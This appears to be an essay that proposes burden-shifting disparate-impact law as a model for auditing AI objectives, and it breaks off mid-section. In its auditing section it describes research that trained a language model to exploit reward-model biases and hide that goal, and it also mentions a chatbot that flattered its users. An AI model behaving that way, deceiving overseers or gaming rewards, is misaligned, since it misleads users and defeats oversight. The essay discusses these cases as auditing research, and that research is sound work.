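# Burden-shifting justification standards as a template for auditing AI objectives

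## The Griggs test and the objectives of AI systems

Under the doctrine of disparate impact in American discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a rule that is neutral on its face but disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Its most useful feature is its procedure, which requires the employer to justify the rule once the people affected have shown the harm. A similar requirement might apply to the developers of AI systems, who choose what the systems are built to maximise. That depends on how closely the two situations match.

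### The diploma and the tests at Duke Power

Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until July 1965, the company openly restricted Black workers to Labor, one of the plant's five departments, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four.

In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for a first post in any department except Labor. In 1965, when it gave up its open colour bar, it extended the requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, took effect, the company began to require new hires outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a diploma. In September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better departments by passing two tests, the Wonderlic, sold as a measure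 of general intelligence, and the Bennett, a test of mechanical understanding. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The Court used figures from outside Duke Power to show how such requirements affected Black and white candidates differently. A footnote to the opinion cited the 1960 census, which found that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It also cited a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. For Duke Power's own plant, the Court relied on the appeals judges' agreement that white workers did far better on the requirements.

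The company offered little justification for the requirements. A vice president testified that it had adopted them because it judged that they would generally improve the workforce, but no one had meaningfully studied whether they were related to the work. White employees hired without diplomas before the diploma rule had continued to do satisfactory work and earn promotions in the departments that the rule now closed to others. Between July 1965 and November 1966, the share of promoted white employees who lacked diplomas was nearly the same as the share of the whole white workforce who lacked them.

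That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Duke Power normally promoted by seniority within a department, so equal promotion rates are a poor measure of how well employees worked. And people without diplomas can do a job satisfactorily even if graduates do it somewhat better on average. The Court wrote only that the record "suggests the possibility" that the requirements were unnecessary. The company still lost because it was responsible for supplying the missing evidence. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had placed on the employer the burden of showing that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question."

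The Court of Appeals had let the requirements stand because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court left that finding in place and noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But it held that good intent does not redeem a requirement that works as a "built-in headwind" for minority groups and is unrelated to measuring ability at the job. The company also could not rely on the fact that professionals had designed the tests. Title VII permits "professionally developed" ability tests, but the Court accepted the EEOC's reading that this covers only job-related ones.

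Burger wrote that employers could still use tests and diplomas, provided that a test measured "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

### Harm, justification, alternative

Griggs contains two steps, a showing of harm and a demand for justification, and later law added a third. Congress wrote the whole sequence into Title VII in 1991, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, and the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* gives the current text. The complaining party must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer can then raise the business necessity defence, which requires it to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." An employer who succeeds can still lose if the complaining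 party proposes a less harmful alternative that would serve the business equally well and the employer refuses to adopt it.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a police chief who requires recruits to run at a certain speed. If the rule has a disproportionate adverse effect on women, the chief has to show a strong connection between that speed and the work. Even if the chief can do so, a rejected recruit might answer that an obstacle course modelled on real call-outs would pick equally capable officers and turn away fewer women.

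A disparity alone is therefore lawful. The employer is liable only if the disparity is "unjustified" or "avoidable," as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) puts it. The structure also applies in housing and credit law, whose wording *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) compares with that of Title VII. A landlord or lender whose practice has a disparate impact must tie it to a legitimate interest or business need. The weight of each side's burden has changed since 1971. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) challenged the doctrine itself, concluding that the Title VII provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The opinion is not binding, as Djuric (2026) notes in *US federal*.

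### What an AI system is trained to maximise

The objective of an AI system is whatever its developer builds or trains it to maximise. Training is a search in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers in the direction that improves some score. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" uses past data to produce the screener that does best on a chosen objective. A job applicant deals only with the screener, but somebody had to choose the objective before the trainer could run.

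Take a hiring model, as an illustration. An employer has files on several thousand past employees, with their schooling, their earlier jobs and a rating from each one's supervisor. The trainer looks for a formula $f$ that turns employee $i$'s file, $x_i$, into a number close to that employee's rating, $y_i$. One common way is to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

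(Minimising an error is the same as maximising its negative, so this counts as maximising an objective.) The supervisor rating is the *target variable*, the recorded outcome that an algorithm is trained to predict. The employer then runs $f$ on new applicants and interviews those with the highest predicted ratings.

Employers want good employees, but personnel files don't directly record who is good. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that someone has to translate "good" into a specific and measurable property, that reasonable people will disagree about how, and that some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others. An employer could use supervisor ratings, sales revenue or length of service, and models trained on these measures could rank the same applicants differently. If supervisors have underrated disabled workers who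 performed as well as everyone else, the person training the model has no way to know, and the model will repeat the error.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of what is really wanted. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) calls the gap between the two "target-construct mismatch". Barocas and Selbst use "proxy" differently, to mean an input that correlates with membership of a protected group. In their example, the firm Evolv built a tool to predict staff turnover and found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Evolv dropped the factor because residential segregation ties distance to race. However, dropping an input does not change the objective, so it does not settle whether an employer should select for low turnover at all.

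A chatbot needs a different kind of objective, because most requests have no single recorded outcome to predict. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system produces some behaviour, receives a score for it and shifts towards behaviour that scores better. The rule that assigns the score is the *reward function*. The reward, write Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, "essentially defines the goal". In their notation the system looks for a policy $\pi$, a way of choosing actions, that maximises

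$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. For some tasks people can write $R$ by hand. To train a simulated body to walk, for example, researchers reward it for staying up and moving forward, and penalize control effort.

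Nobody has a formula like that for a helpful answer, so developers train a second model to supply the score. This is a *reward model*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the procedure. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, since their choices between pairs are more consistent than marks out of ten would be. The reward model, itself a language model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. If people preferred answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$, the usual training rule is to minimise

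$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A reward model that puts the preferred answer two points ahead incurs a penalty of about 0.13. If it puts that answer two points behind, the penalty is about 2.13. Once the reward model matches people's choices well enough, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that it scores highly. The judgments need not all come from people: *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites Constitutional AI, a method that relies partly on feedback from an AI guided by explicit principles.

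The chatbot's reward is thus a score from the reward model that stands in for a rater's choice, which itself stands in for the quality of the answer. If raters tend to prefer long and confident answers, the reward model will tend to give those answers higher scores.

### The objective as a diploma rule

Duke Power wanted capable workers and required diplomas. The employer in the illustration wants good employees and trains a model on ratings, and the chatbot's developer wants helpful answers and trains the chatbot on a reward model's score. Each measure is a neutral-looking proxy chosen by the party that benefits from it.

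These measures are useful partly because they save money. Barocas and Selbst observe that credentials attract employers because they provide pertinent information at no cost. Supervisor ratings are already on file, and developers use reward models because live human feedback on every answer would cost too much. There is nothing sinister in this, but the savings go to whoever chose the measure, while much of the harm from a bad fit falls on rejected applicants or misled users, who had no say in the choice and usually cannot see the evidence for it.

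Applied to AI, the three steps would work roughly as follows. First, a critic shows that a system causes harm and traces the harm to its objective. The developer who trained the system, or the deployer who uses it on people, must then produce evidence that the objective tracks the legitimate purpose it stands in for. If they can, the critic may still propose another objective that serves the same purpose with less harm.

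Several legal scholars and computer scientists have come close to this for predictive models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes that a defendant should have to justify its definition of model performance. Barocas and Selbst argue that under existing law an employer could be liable for carelessly specifying the problem if it trained a model to find a trait that is not sufficiently related to the job. Kleinberg and colleagues think an algorithm's objective can be easier to establish than a person's reasons, provided that the law makes companies keep training records, because those records show exactly what the trainer maximised. Duke Power's reasons, by contrast, had to come from a vice president's testimony. But Kleinberg and colleagues confine their argument to screening decisions and say that other kinds of algorithm need separate analysis. A reward model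 is a harder case for transparency because it is a large neural network, and an auditor with a complete copy still has to find out what it rewards.

Even in hiring, an AI objective corresponds to the measure used to judge a selection rule, not to the rule itself. If Duke Power had tried to defend its diploma rule with data, it might well have checked whether graduates got better supervisor ratings. The ratings would have been the outcome measure for judging the rule. A model trained to predict ratings will usually correlate with them because it was selected for that. If the employer can offer that correlation as its whole justification, it never has to defend the use of ratings as the measure. A justification standard for AI objectives has to require that defense.

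Two further differences matter more for chatbots than for hiring models. First, Title VII applies only when harm is tied to a characteristic it lists, such as race or sex, and many AI harms are not. A chatbot that pads its answers or sounds too confident may do so for everybody, which leaves no better-treated group for comparison. Second, the doctrine's usual rationales are hard to apply to such harms. Kleinberg and colleagues describe one view on which the demand for justification exposes hidden bad motives, and another on which it counters the subordination of particular groups regardless of motive. Neither covers an unintended fault that affects everybody. An argument for shifting the burden in that case would need a different rationale, most plausibly that the developer chose the measure and holds the evidence about it.

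The other difference is that the Wonderlic test only sorted applicants, while training changes the chatbot to give whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which the proxy score kept rising through training while a stronger measure of quality first rose and then fell. A developer could therefore show that the reward model agreed well with human raters before training, but that agreement might not hold for the answers the trained chatbot gives.

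## Showing harm and tracing it to an objective

Before an employer has to justify a selection rule, the person challenging it must show that one group fares worse and that a particular practice causes the difference. Showing the difference is mostly arithmetic, although courts and agencies disagree about which calculation to use. Proving the cause is harder, especially for AI systems, because an auditor cannot tell from a harmful answer alone which part of the training produced it.

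### Measuring the gap

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. An investigator calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the employer selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact.

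The two-proportion z test measures something else, namely how easily chance could have produced the gap. If two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants and selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $p$ is the selection rate for everyone together, then

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the gap that luck would typically produce if both groups had the same chance. By convention, a gap is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by luck about one time in twenty.

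Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 36 of 80 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, so the four-fifths rule flags the case. The overall rate is 96 out of 180, or 0.533, which gives a standard error of 0.075 and a $z$ of about 2.0. The z test also flags the case, but only just. If the employer had selected one more woman, $z$ would have been 1.84 and the test would not have flagged it.

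If a bigger employer selects 600 of 1,000 men and 530 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule. But $z$ is about 3.2, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 times. The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a small firm selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.75 again, but $z$ is only 0.95.

The two measures disagree because the ratio ignores the number of applicants, while $z$ grows with it even if the rates stay the same. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

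Software for checking AI fairness often drops those qualifications and reports the bare ratio, with a cut-off of 0.8, as a "disparate impact" score. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that the rule is a shortcut for regulators with limited resources. In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to show disparate impact, and judges give more weight to significance tests. The formula that programmers made from the rule also compares a minority with the majority, rather than comparing each group with whichever group does best, as the guidelines do, so it can't flag a case in which the majority does worse.

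Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. This matters a lot for AI, where the harm is often an uncommon failure. If a system handles 98% of one group's requests properly and 94% of another's, the ratio of success rates is 0.96, which looks fine, but the system fails the second group three times as often.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The EEOC's plan to rescind them went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, and noted that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines in their own way. The Justice Department had also attacked the guidelines in its June opinion. Rescission would remove the agency's rule of thumb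 but not the statutory requirement to show a disparate impact, which has no numerical threshold.

### Gaps that are real but small

Courts disagree about whether a well-proven disparity can be too small to count. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), which concerned a hair test for drugs given to the city's police officers, a federal appeals court accepted a difference of one percentage point. In *Frazier v. Garrison* (1993), another federal appeals court had dismissed a difference of 4.5 points as trivial. In *Disparate Statistics* (2017), Tobia argues that judges use "practical significance" to cover both whether the evidence is convincing and whether the gap is big enough, and that only the first question belongs at this step. The size of the gap can matter later, when the employer defends the rule.

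That position has large consequences for AI, because AI systems make so many decisions. With a million decisions divided equally between two groups, selection rates of 60.0% and 59.8% differ significantly ($z = 2.04$). If any significant difference is enough, developers will have to justify almost every widely used system. This might be acceptable if justification were easy, but it would be bad if it took a lawsuit each time. A developer who chose an objective for good reasons ought to have those reasons on file.

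### The choice of baseline

A gap has to be measured against a comparison population. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, an investigator who wants to know whether a fire service disadvantages women in Brooklyn could compare the firefighters there with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

A school admissions case from Montgomery County, Maryland, shows how much this can matter. The county has four selective magnet middle school programmes. Since the 2021–22 school year, the district has screened every fifth-grader, put those with good enough grades and test scores into a pool, and drawn names from it by lottery. To qualify, a pupil must reach the 85th percentile on a reading or maths test, measured against pupils from schools with similar levels of poverty.

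A parents' group, the Association for Education Fairness, alleges that the district designed this to hold down the number of Asian American pupils, many of whom attend low-poverty schools. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the group calculates that, on a single county-wide scale, the maths cut-off equals the 93rd percentile for pupils from the lowest-poverty schools and the 60th for those from the highest-poverty schools.

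The district court's opinion, reprinted in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026), gives the Asian American share of applicants and of admitted pupils for the last year of the old process and the first year of the lottery:

| School | Applicants, 2020–21 | Admitted, 2020–21 | Applicants, 2021–22 | Admitted, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 21.9% | 44.4% | 16.5% | 29.3% |
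| Martin Luther King Jr. | 21.9% | 24.3% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| Takoma Park | 16.1% | 35.4% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Eastern | 16.1% | 23.9% | 13.2% | 22.3% |

Whether the admissions round at Takoma Park did serious harm to Asian American pupils or none at all depends on the baseline. Their share of places fell by two-fifths from the year before, but they were about 1.7 times as likely as that year's other applicants to get a place.

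Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) argues that the Asian American share of admitted pupils rose at two of the four schools. In the court's table, it rose at only one, Martin Luther King Jr., and fell at Eastern from 23.9% to 22.3%. But the Asian American share of applicants also fell, and the ratio of admitted share to applicant share at Eastern rose from about 1.5 to 1.7. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead in this way because the applicants change along with the rule.

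The district judge used the before-and-after comparison in 2021 and dropped it in 2022. Judge Toby Heytens had persuaded her, writing in a similar Virginia case that the comparison turns the old policy into a floor for every later one. A school district whose old policy was harming some group would then struggle to change it. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal in February 2026. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) quotes the parents' reply that under the applicant-pool baseline, a government can choose a racial target, hit it, and never face questions about its intent.

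On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide, in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that the group allegedly harmed did worse than its share of the applicant pool. The last of the main briefs is due in January 2027.

This is a constitutional case about intentional discrimination, so the parents have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and impact is only evidence of that purpose. A Title VII plaintiff relying on disparate impact doesn't have to prove purpose, so the ruling will not directly settle which baseline applies in employment cases. It could still influence them, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

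Neither baseline isolates the effect of the poverty adjustment. To isolate it, one would apply a single county-wide cut-off to the 2021–22 pupils and see who would have entered the pool. Schools can calculate this if they keep the scores. An auditor can often do something similar with AI systems by giving the same cases to two systems that differ only in what their developer trained them to maximise. But the auditor still has to choose the second objective, and choosing last year's objective brings back the problem that Heytens described.

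### The particular practice

Under Title VII, a worker has to show that "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparate impact, not just that the employer's overall results are unequal. The Supreme Court required this specificity in *Wards Cove* (1989), and Congress kept the requirement in 1991 with one exception.

The requirement also limits how the employer can respond. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written test before being considered. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). The agency then promoted 11 Black candidates (23% of the original 48) and 35 white candidates (14% of the original 259). It argued that no harm had occurred, since Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate overall.

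The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four. Title VII protects individuals, and the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion because of it. The later promotions went to candidates who had passed, and if the test was unrelated to the job, treating those candidates fairly did not justify excluding the others.

*Teal* probably wouldn't help the Montgomery County parents much, even if Title VII applied, although they also complain about one stage of a longer process. The final stage of that process is a lottery, so the admitted pupils should roughly resemble the qualifying pool, and an audit of the qualifying stage alone would produce much the same figures.

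AI developers sometimes add a filter or a later round of training that offsets the harm from an earlier round. By the reasoning in *Teal*, a good average is no defence if the people helped by the addition are not the ones the earlier round hurt.

Under the 1991 exception, if the complaining party can show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The memorandum that Congress designated as the provision's legislative history gives the example of combined height and weight requirements, which Alabama had used as a measure of strength for prison guards.

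A hiring model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score seems to fit the exception, since no single input decides the outcome. A chatbot trained on several rewards at once might also fit. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI suggested that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

But whether the parts are separable depends on who is separating them. A developer can remove one of a chatbot's rewards and train it again, which a critic who can only type questions into it can't do. If the exception depended on what the critic can do, nearly every AI system would count as a single practice, and the developer would have to defend all of it at once. Far fewer would count if it depended on what the developer can do, but the critic would then need the developer's help to get past the first step.

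### Four layers of an objective

"The objective" of an AI system can mean the developer's intended goal, the written specification of that goal, the quantity that the training process can compute from the specification, or the tendencies of the trained system, which may not match that quantity. A critic who wants to trace harm to the objective has to know which of these is meant.

| Layer | Hiring model | Chatbot |
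|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Good employees | Helpful and honest answers |
| Written specification | An instruction to predict supervisor ratings | Guidelines for raters, or a document of principles |
| Training reward or target | Small errors on past employees' ratings | The reward model's score, plus any other terms |
| Acquired goal | The pattern that the formula picked up | What the chatbot tends to bring about in new situations |

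("Goal" is a generous word for what a hiring formula acquires, but the formula can still track something other than its target.)

Suppose a chatbot flatters people. Perhaps the company wanted users to spend more time with it, and they did. The company may instead have wanted honesty but told raters in its guidelines to prize warmth. Or the guidelines were fine, but the reward model learned to score agreement highly because raters often preferred agreeable answers. The reward may also have been sound on everything the developer tested, while the chatbot still learned a general habit of pleasing people that shows up in other situations. The transcripts could look identical in all of these cases, but each would need a different repair.

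An experiment with a video game illustrates the last possibility. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the right end. The reward was correct throughout, but running right had worked just as well in training. When the researchers placed coins at random in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

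A developer facing that sort of harm could truthfully say that nobody rewarded it, and an audit confined to the training reward would find nothing wrong. That alone shouldn't let the developer escape the first step, because the developer also chose the training examples that left the two goals indistinguishable. The critic can therefore fairly challenge the combination of reward and training data.

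### Auditing for an acquired goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor can find out what goal a language model has acquired. They trained a model to have the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even if users wouldn't want it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. The model also exploited those five, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

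Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into pieces people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

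This result is encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but it is weaker evidence that access made the difference, since only one team lacked it and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The documents about reward models were also in the training data for anyone who thought to search for them, and a goal that arises by accident is unlikely to come with a written description.

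Later work has replaced the human teams with AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent working on the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Their agent did best with tools that work through conversation alone, which complicates the lesson about access. Models trained on invented documents were also easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, so the 2025 results may somewhat overstate how well auditing works.

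In all of these tests the researchers planted what the auditors were looking for, so they could check whether an auditor had found it. Nobody can check an auditor's findings about a deployed system this way. Even an auditor who correctly identifies a goal the system acquired hasn't shown which part of training produced it.

### Changing one term and training again

The most direct evidence of cause is a retraining comparison. Suppose the training reward is a weighted sum of several terms:

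$$R=w_1R_1+w_2R_2+\dots+w_kR_k$$

$R_1$ might be a score for raters' preferences, $R_2$ one for users' clicks on a thumbs-up button, and $R_3$ a penalty for breaking safety rules. Let $H(w)$ be the rate of some harm in a system trained with weights $w$. The developer sets $w_j$ to zero, keeps everything else the same, trains again, and measures

$$\Delta_j=H(w)-H(w\text{ with }w_j=0)$$

If the harm mostly disappears, term $j$ was a cause of it. "Everything else" includes the starting model, the data and the length of training.

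An auditor needs more than one run of each version because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and two runs with identical settings can behave differently. An auditor who reads 10,000 answers from one run learns a lot about that run but little about how another would have turned out. With three runs of each version, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six come out worst. If the term made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three runs containing it came out worst. With four runs of each, the chance would be 1 in 70. That is decent evidence, but it is very expensive to get for a large model.

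Removing a term also gives the remaining terms more relative influence, so the harm might fall because the safety penalty now counts for more. An auditor can check this by trying several values of $w_j$ and by changing an unrelated term's weight to the same degree. If the harm rises steadily with $w_j$ and hardly changes with the other weight, the case that the removed term causes the harm is much stronger.

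Reward terms can also interact. A chatbot might give harmful flattery in 2% of answers with neither of two reward terms, 3% with either one alone, and 12% with both. Removing either term would cut the rate by nine points, so each would appear responsible for most of the harm, although the two together added only ten. There would be no point in arguing over which one is the real cause. The inseparability clause makes sense here, and the experiment itself provides the evidence for treating the two terms as a pair.

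Developers can test the disputed term more cheaply than by retraining the full model from scratch. They can resume training from a copy saved partway through, or train a smaller model and assume that the large one would respond similarly. They can also skip retraining, have the chatbot write many answers to each question, and compare the answers that score highest with and without the disputed term in the reward. That shows how the term changes which answers are favoured, but it may miss strange behaviour that emerges only after long training.

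A retraining comparison can also help tell the layers apart. If changing the reward removes the harm, the reward was at least part of the problem. If changing the training examples removes the harm while the reward stays the same, as in the coin game, the critic should examine what the system learned and why.

### Harm without a comparison group

All of the statistics above need two groups, so something else has to trigger the demand for justification when a chatbot misleads everybody equally. Tobia's argument against asking whether a gap is big enough doesn't carry over to these cases. Zero difference is a natural starting point when comparing groups, but every useful system does some harm to someone, so somebody has to choose a threshold above zero to avoid demanding justification for all of them.

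The simplest trigger is a harm rate fixed in advance, for example one seriously misleading answer per thousand medical questions. It would miss rare but terrible harms because samples are limited. An auditor has to check about 3,000 answers and find nothing wrong even to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence. It would also miss any harm the graders fail to recognise.

Rare disasters need a separate trigger. A single grave incident could serve if there is evidence that training rewarded the conduct behind it. Aviation regulators likewise do not wait for a statistically significant number of crashes before acting. But an incident trigger depends on somebody noticing and reporting the event, and it is useless for harm that builds up slowly.

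Another approach is to monitor the objective itself. If the training reward keeps rising while an independent measure of what people want levels off or falls, the developer should have to explain why. This trigger fits the purpose best because the evidence of harm already implicates the objective. It has two weaknesses. The developer holds the training records, and the independent measure may miss the same problems as the reward, as it would if the same kind of rater supplied both. A reward that was bad from the start would then pass, because the flawed measure would keep rising with it.

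The remaining option is to compare the system with its predecessor, a rival, or whatever people used before. This shows when a new version is worse than the old one. But it also makes the old version the minimum standard for new ones, with the drawback Heytens saw in school admissions, and it misses any harm shared by all the available systems.

A sensible regime would let any of these four start the inquiry, since each covers cases the others miss. But all four could miss a slight push on users' opinions if every chatbot gives the same push and no one has thought to measure it.

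## Who must prove what, and how convincingly

After a critic shows harm and traces it to an objective, someone must decide whether the objective is justified, often with limited evidence. The result then depends on which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and on how strong a justification must be. American law has changed on both points since *Griggs*, and the executive branch is now trying to change it again.

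### Production and persuasion

A *burden of production* is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. A *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the party who carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose a critic has proved that a chatbot's training reward leads it to mislead users. The only open question is whether the reward is justified, and the critic has no evidence of their own about that. The outcome then depends on the developer's burden and on what the developer offers:

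| What the developer offers | No burden | Production only | Production and persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Some evidence, leaving the question even | Wins | Wins | Loses |
| Convincing evidence | Wins | Wins | Wins |

A developer who says nothing loses under either burden, but the outcomes can differ when the developer offers a little evidence. An engineer's sworn statement that users seem to like the answers the reward favours would probably satisfy a burden of production, and the critic would then have to prove the engineer wrong. If the developer had the burden of persuasion, the same statement would probably not be enough, because it gives the decision-maker very little evidence.

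### From Burdine to Meacham

Joyce Ann Burdine alleged intentional sex discrimination after a Texas state agency dismissed her in a reorganisation and gave a man the supervisor's post she had applied for. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer in such a case has only a burden of production. Once the employee makes out an initial case, the employer must offer evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision, or it loses. But it doesn't have to convince the court that this was its real reason. The employee has the burden of persuasion throughout. The Supreme Court also rejected the appeals court's requirement that the agency prove the man was better qualified.

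This makes sense for intentional discrimination, because the employer's reason bears on what the employee has to prove. If the reason may be genuine, the discrimination may not have happened.

In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Court divided the burden in the same way for disparate impact. The case came from Alaskan salmon canneries where most workers on the canning lines were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. By five votes to four, the Court held that the employer had to produce evidence of a business justification and that the workers had to disprove it. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that intent plays no part in such a case. He argued that the employer's justification is a separate excuse for a proven harm, and that the law normally makes whoever offers an excuse prove it. For example, a debtor who claims to have paid already must prove the payment.

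Congress sided with Stevens in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity and defines that word to cover the burdens of production and persuasion. The Act uses the same word for the worker's showing of impact and for the proposed alternative, so each side has to persuade on its own steps.

*Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) concerned age discrimination in layoffs. Knolls, a contractor that worked on the Navy's nuclear reactors, had managers score employees for performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for years of service. Of the 31 salaried employees it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The age discrimination statute excuses a practice that rests on "reasonable factors other than age." The Court held that the employer must prove that its factors were reasonable, and admitted that this would make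 such cases harder and costlier to defend.

Knolls had the heavier burden but a fairly lenient standard, because reasonableness is easier to show than necessity. The burden and the standard can be set separately. A regulator could make AI developers carry the burden of persuasion but require them to prove only that an objective is reasonable.

### How necessary is necessary?

*Griggs* was vague about how strong a justification has to be. Spiropoulos (1996), in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, notes that the opinion requires a job requirement to be "significantly related" to job performance in one place and merely related to it in another. Many lower courts went further and made employers prove that a practice was essential to the business, which very few could do. *Wards Cove* then required only that a practice serve legitimate goals in a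 significant way. The 1991 Act purports to restore the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*, but the earlier cases were inconsistent. Both sides claimed victory, and Spiropoulos concludes that neither can prove its claim.

*Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) set one of the stricter standards. SEPTA, which runs public transport in and around Philadelphia, required applicants for its transit police to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. On average over 1991, 1993 and 1996, about 12% of the women and almost 60% of the men passed. A federal appeals court held that a cut-off with such an effect must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully, so it wasn't enough to show that fitter officers are generally better officers.

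SEPTA still won when the case returned to the appeals court in 2002. According to the evidence, 70% to 90% of people who passed the run could meet the job's physical standards, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed it. So an employer can satisfy a strict standard, at least where the work involves something as measurable as running. The result also depended on the court accepting those physical standards as a fair description of police work.

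Spiropoulos proposes a sliding scale, with a strict standard for most jobs and a looser one for work so difficult, responsible or risky to the public that nobody can measure the necessary qualities empirically. This would be a bad rule for AI. A general-purpose chatbot's purpose is hard to measure, so its developer would get the looser standard, and developers would have a reason to keep their stated purposes vague. Public risk may well also call for a stricter standard for powerful AI systems, because the dangerous mistake there may be keeping a wrong objective, while with an airline pilot it is dropping a necessary requirement.

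### The 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, proposed a much weaker standard than any of these in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June opinion that challenged the doctrine.

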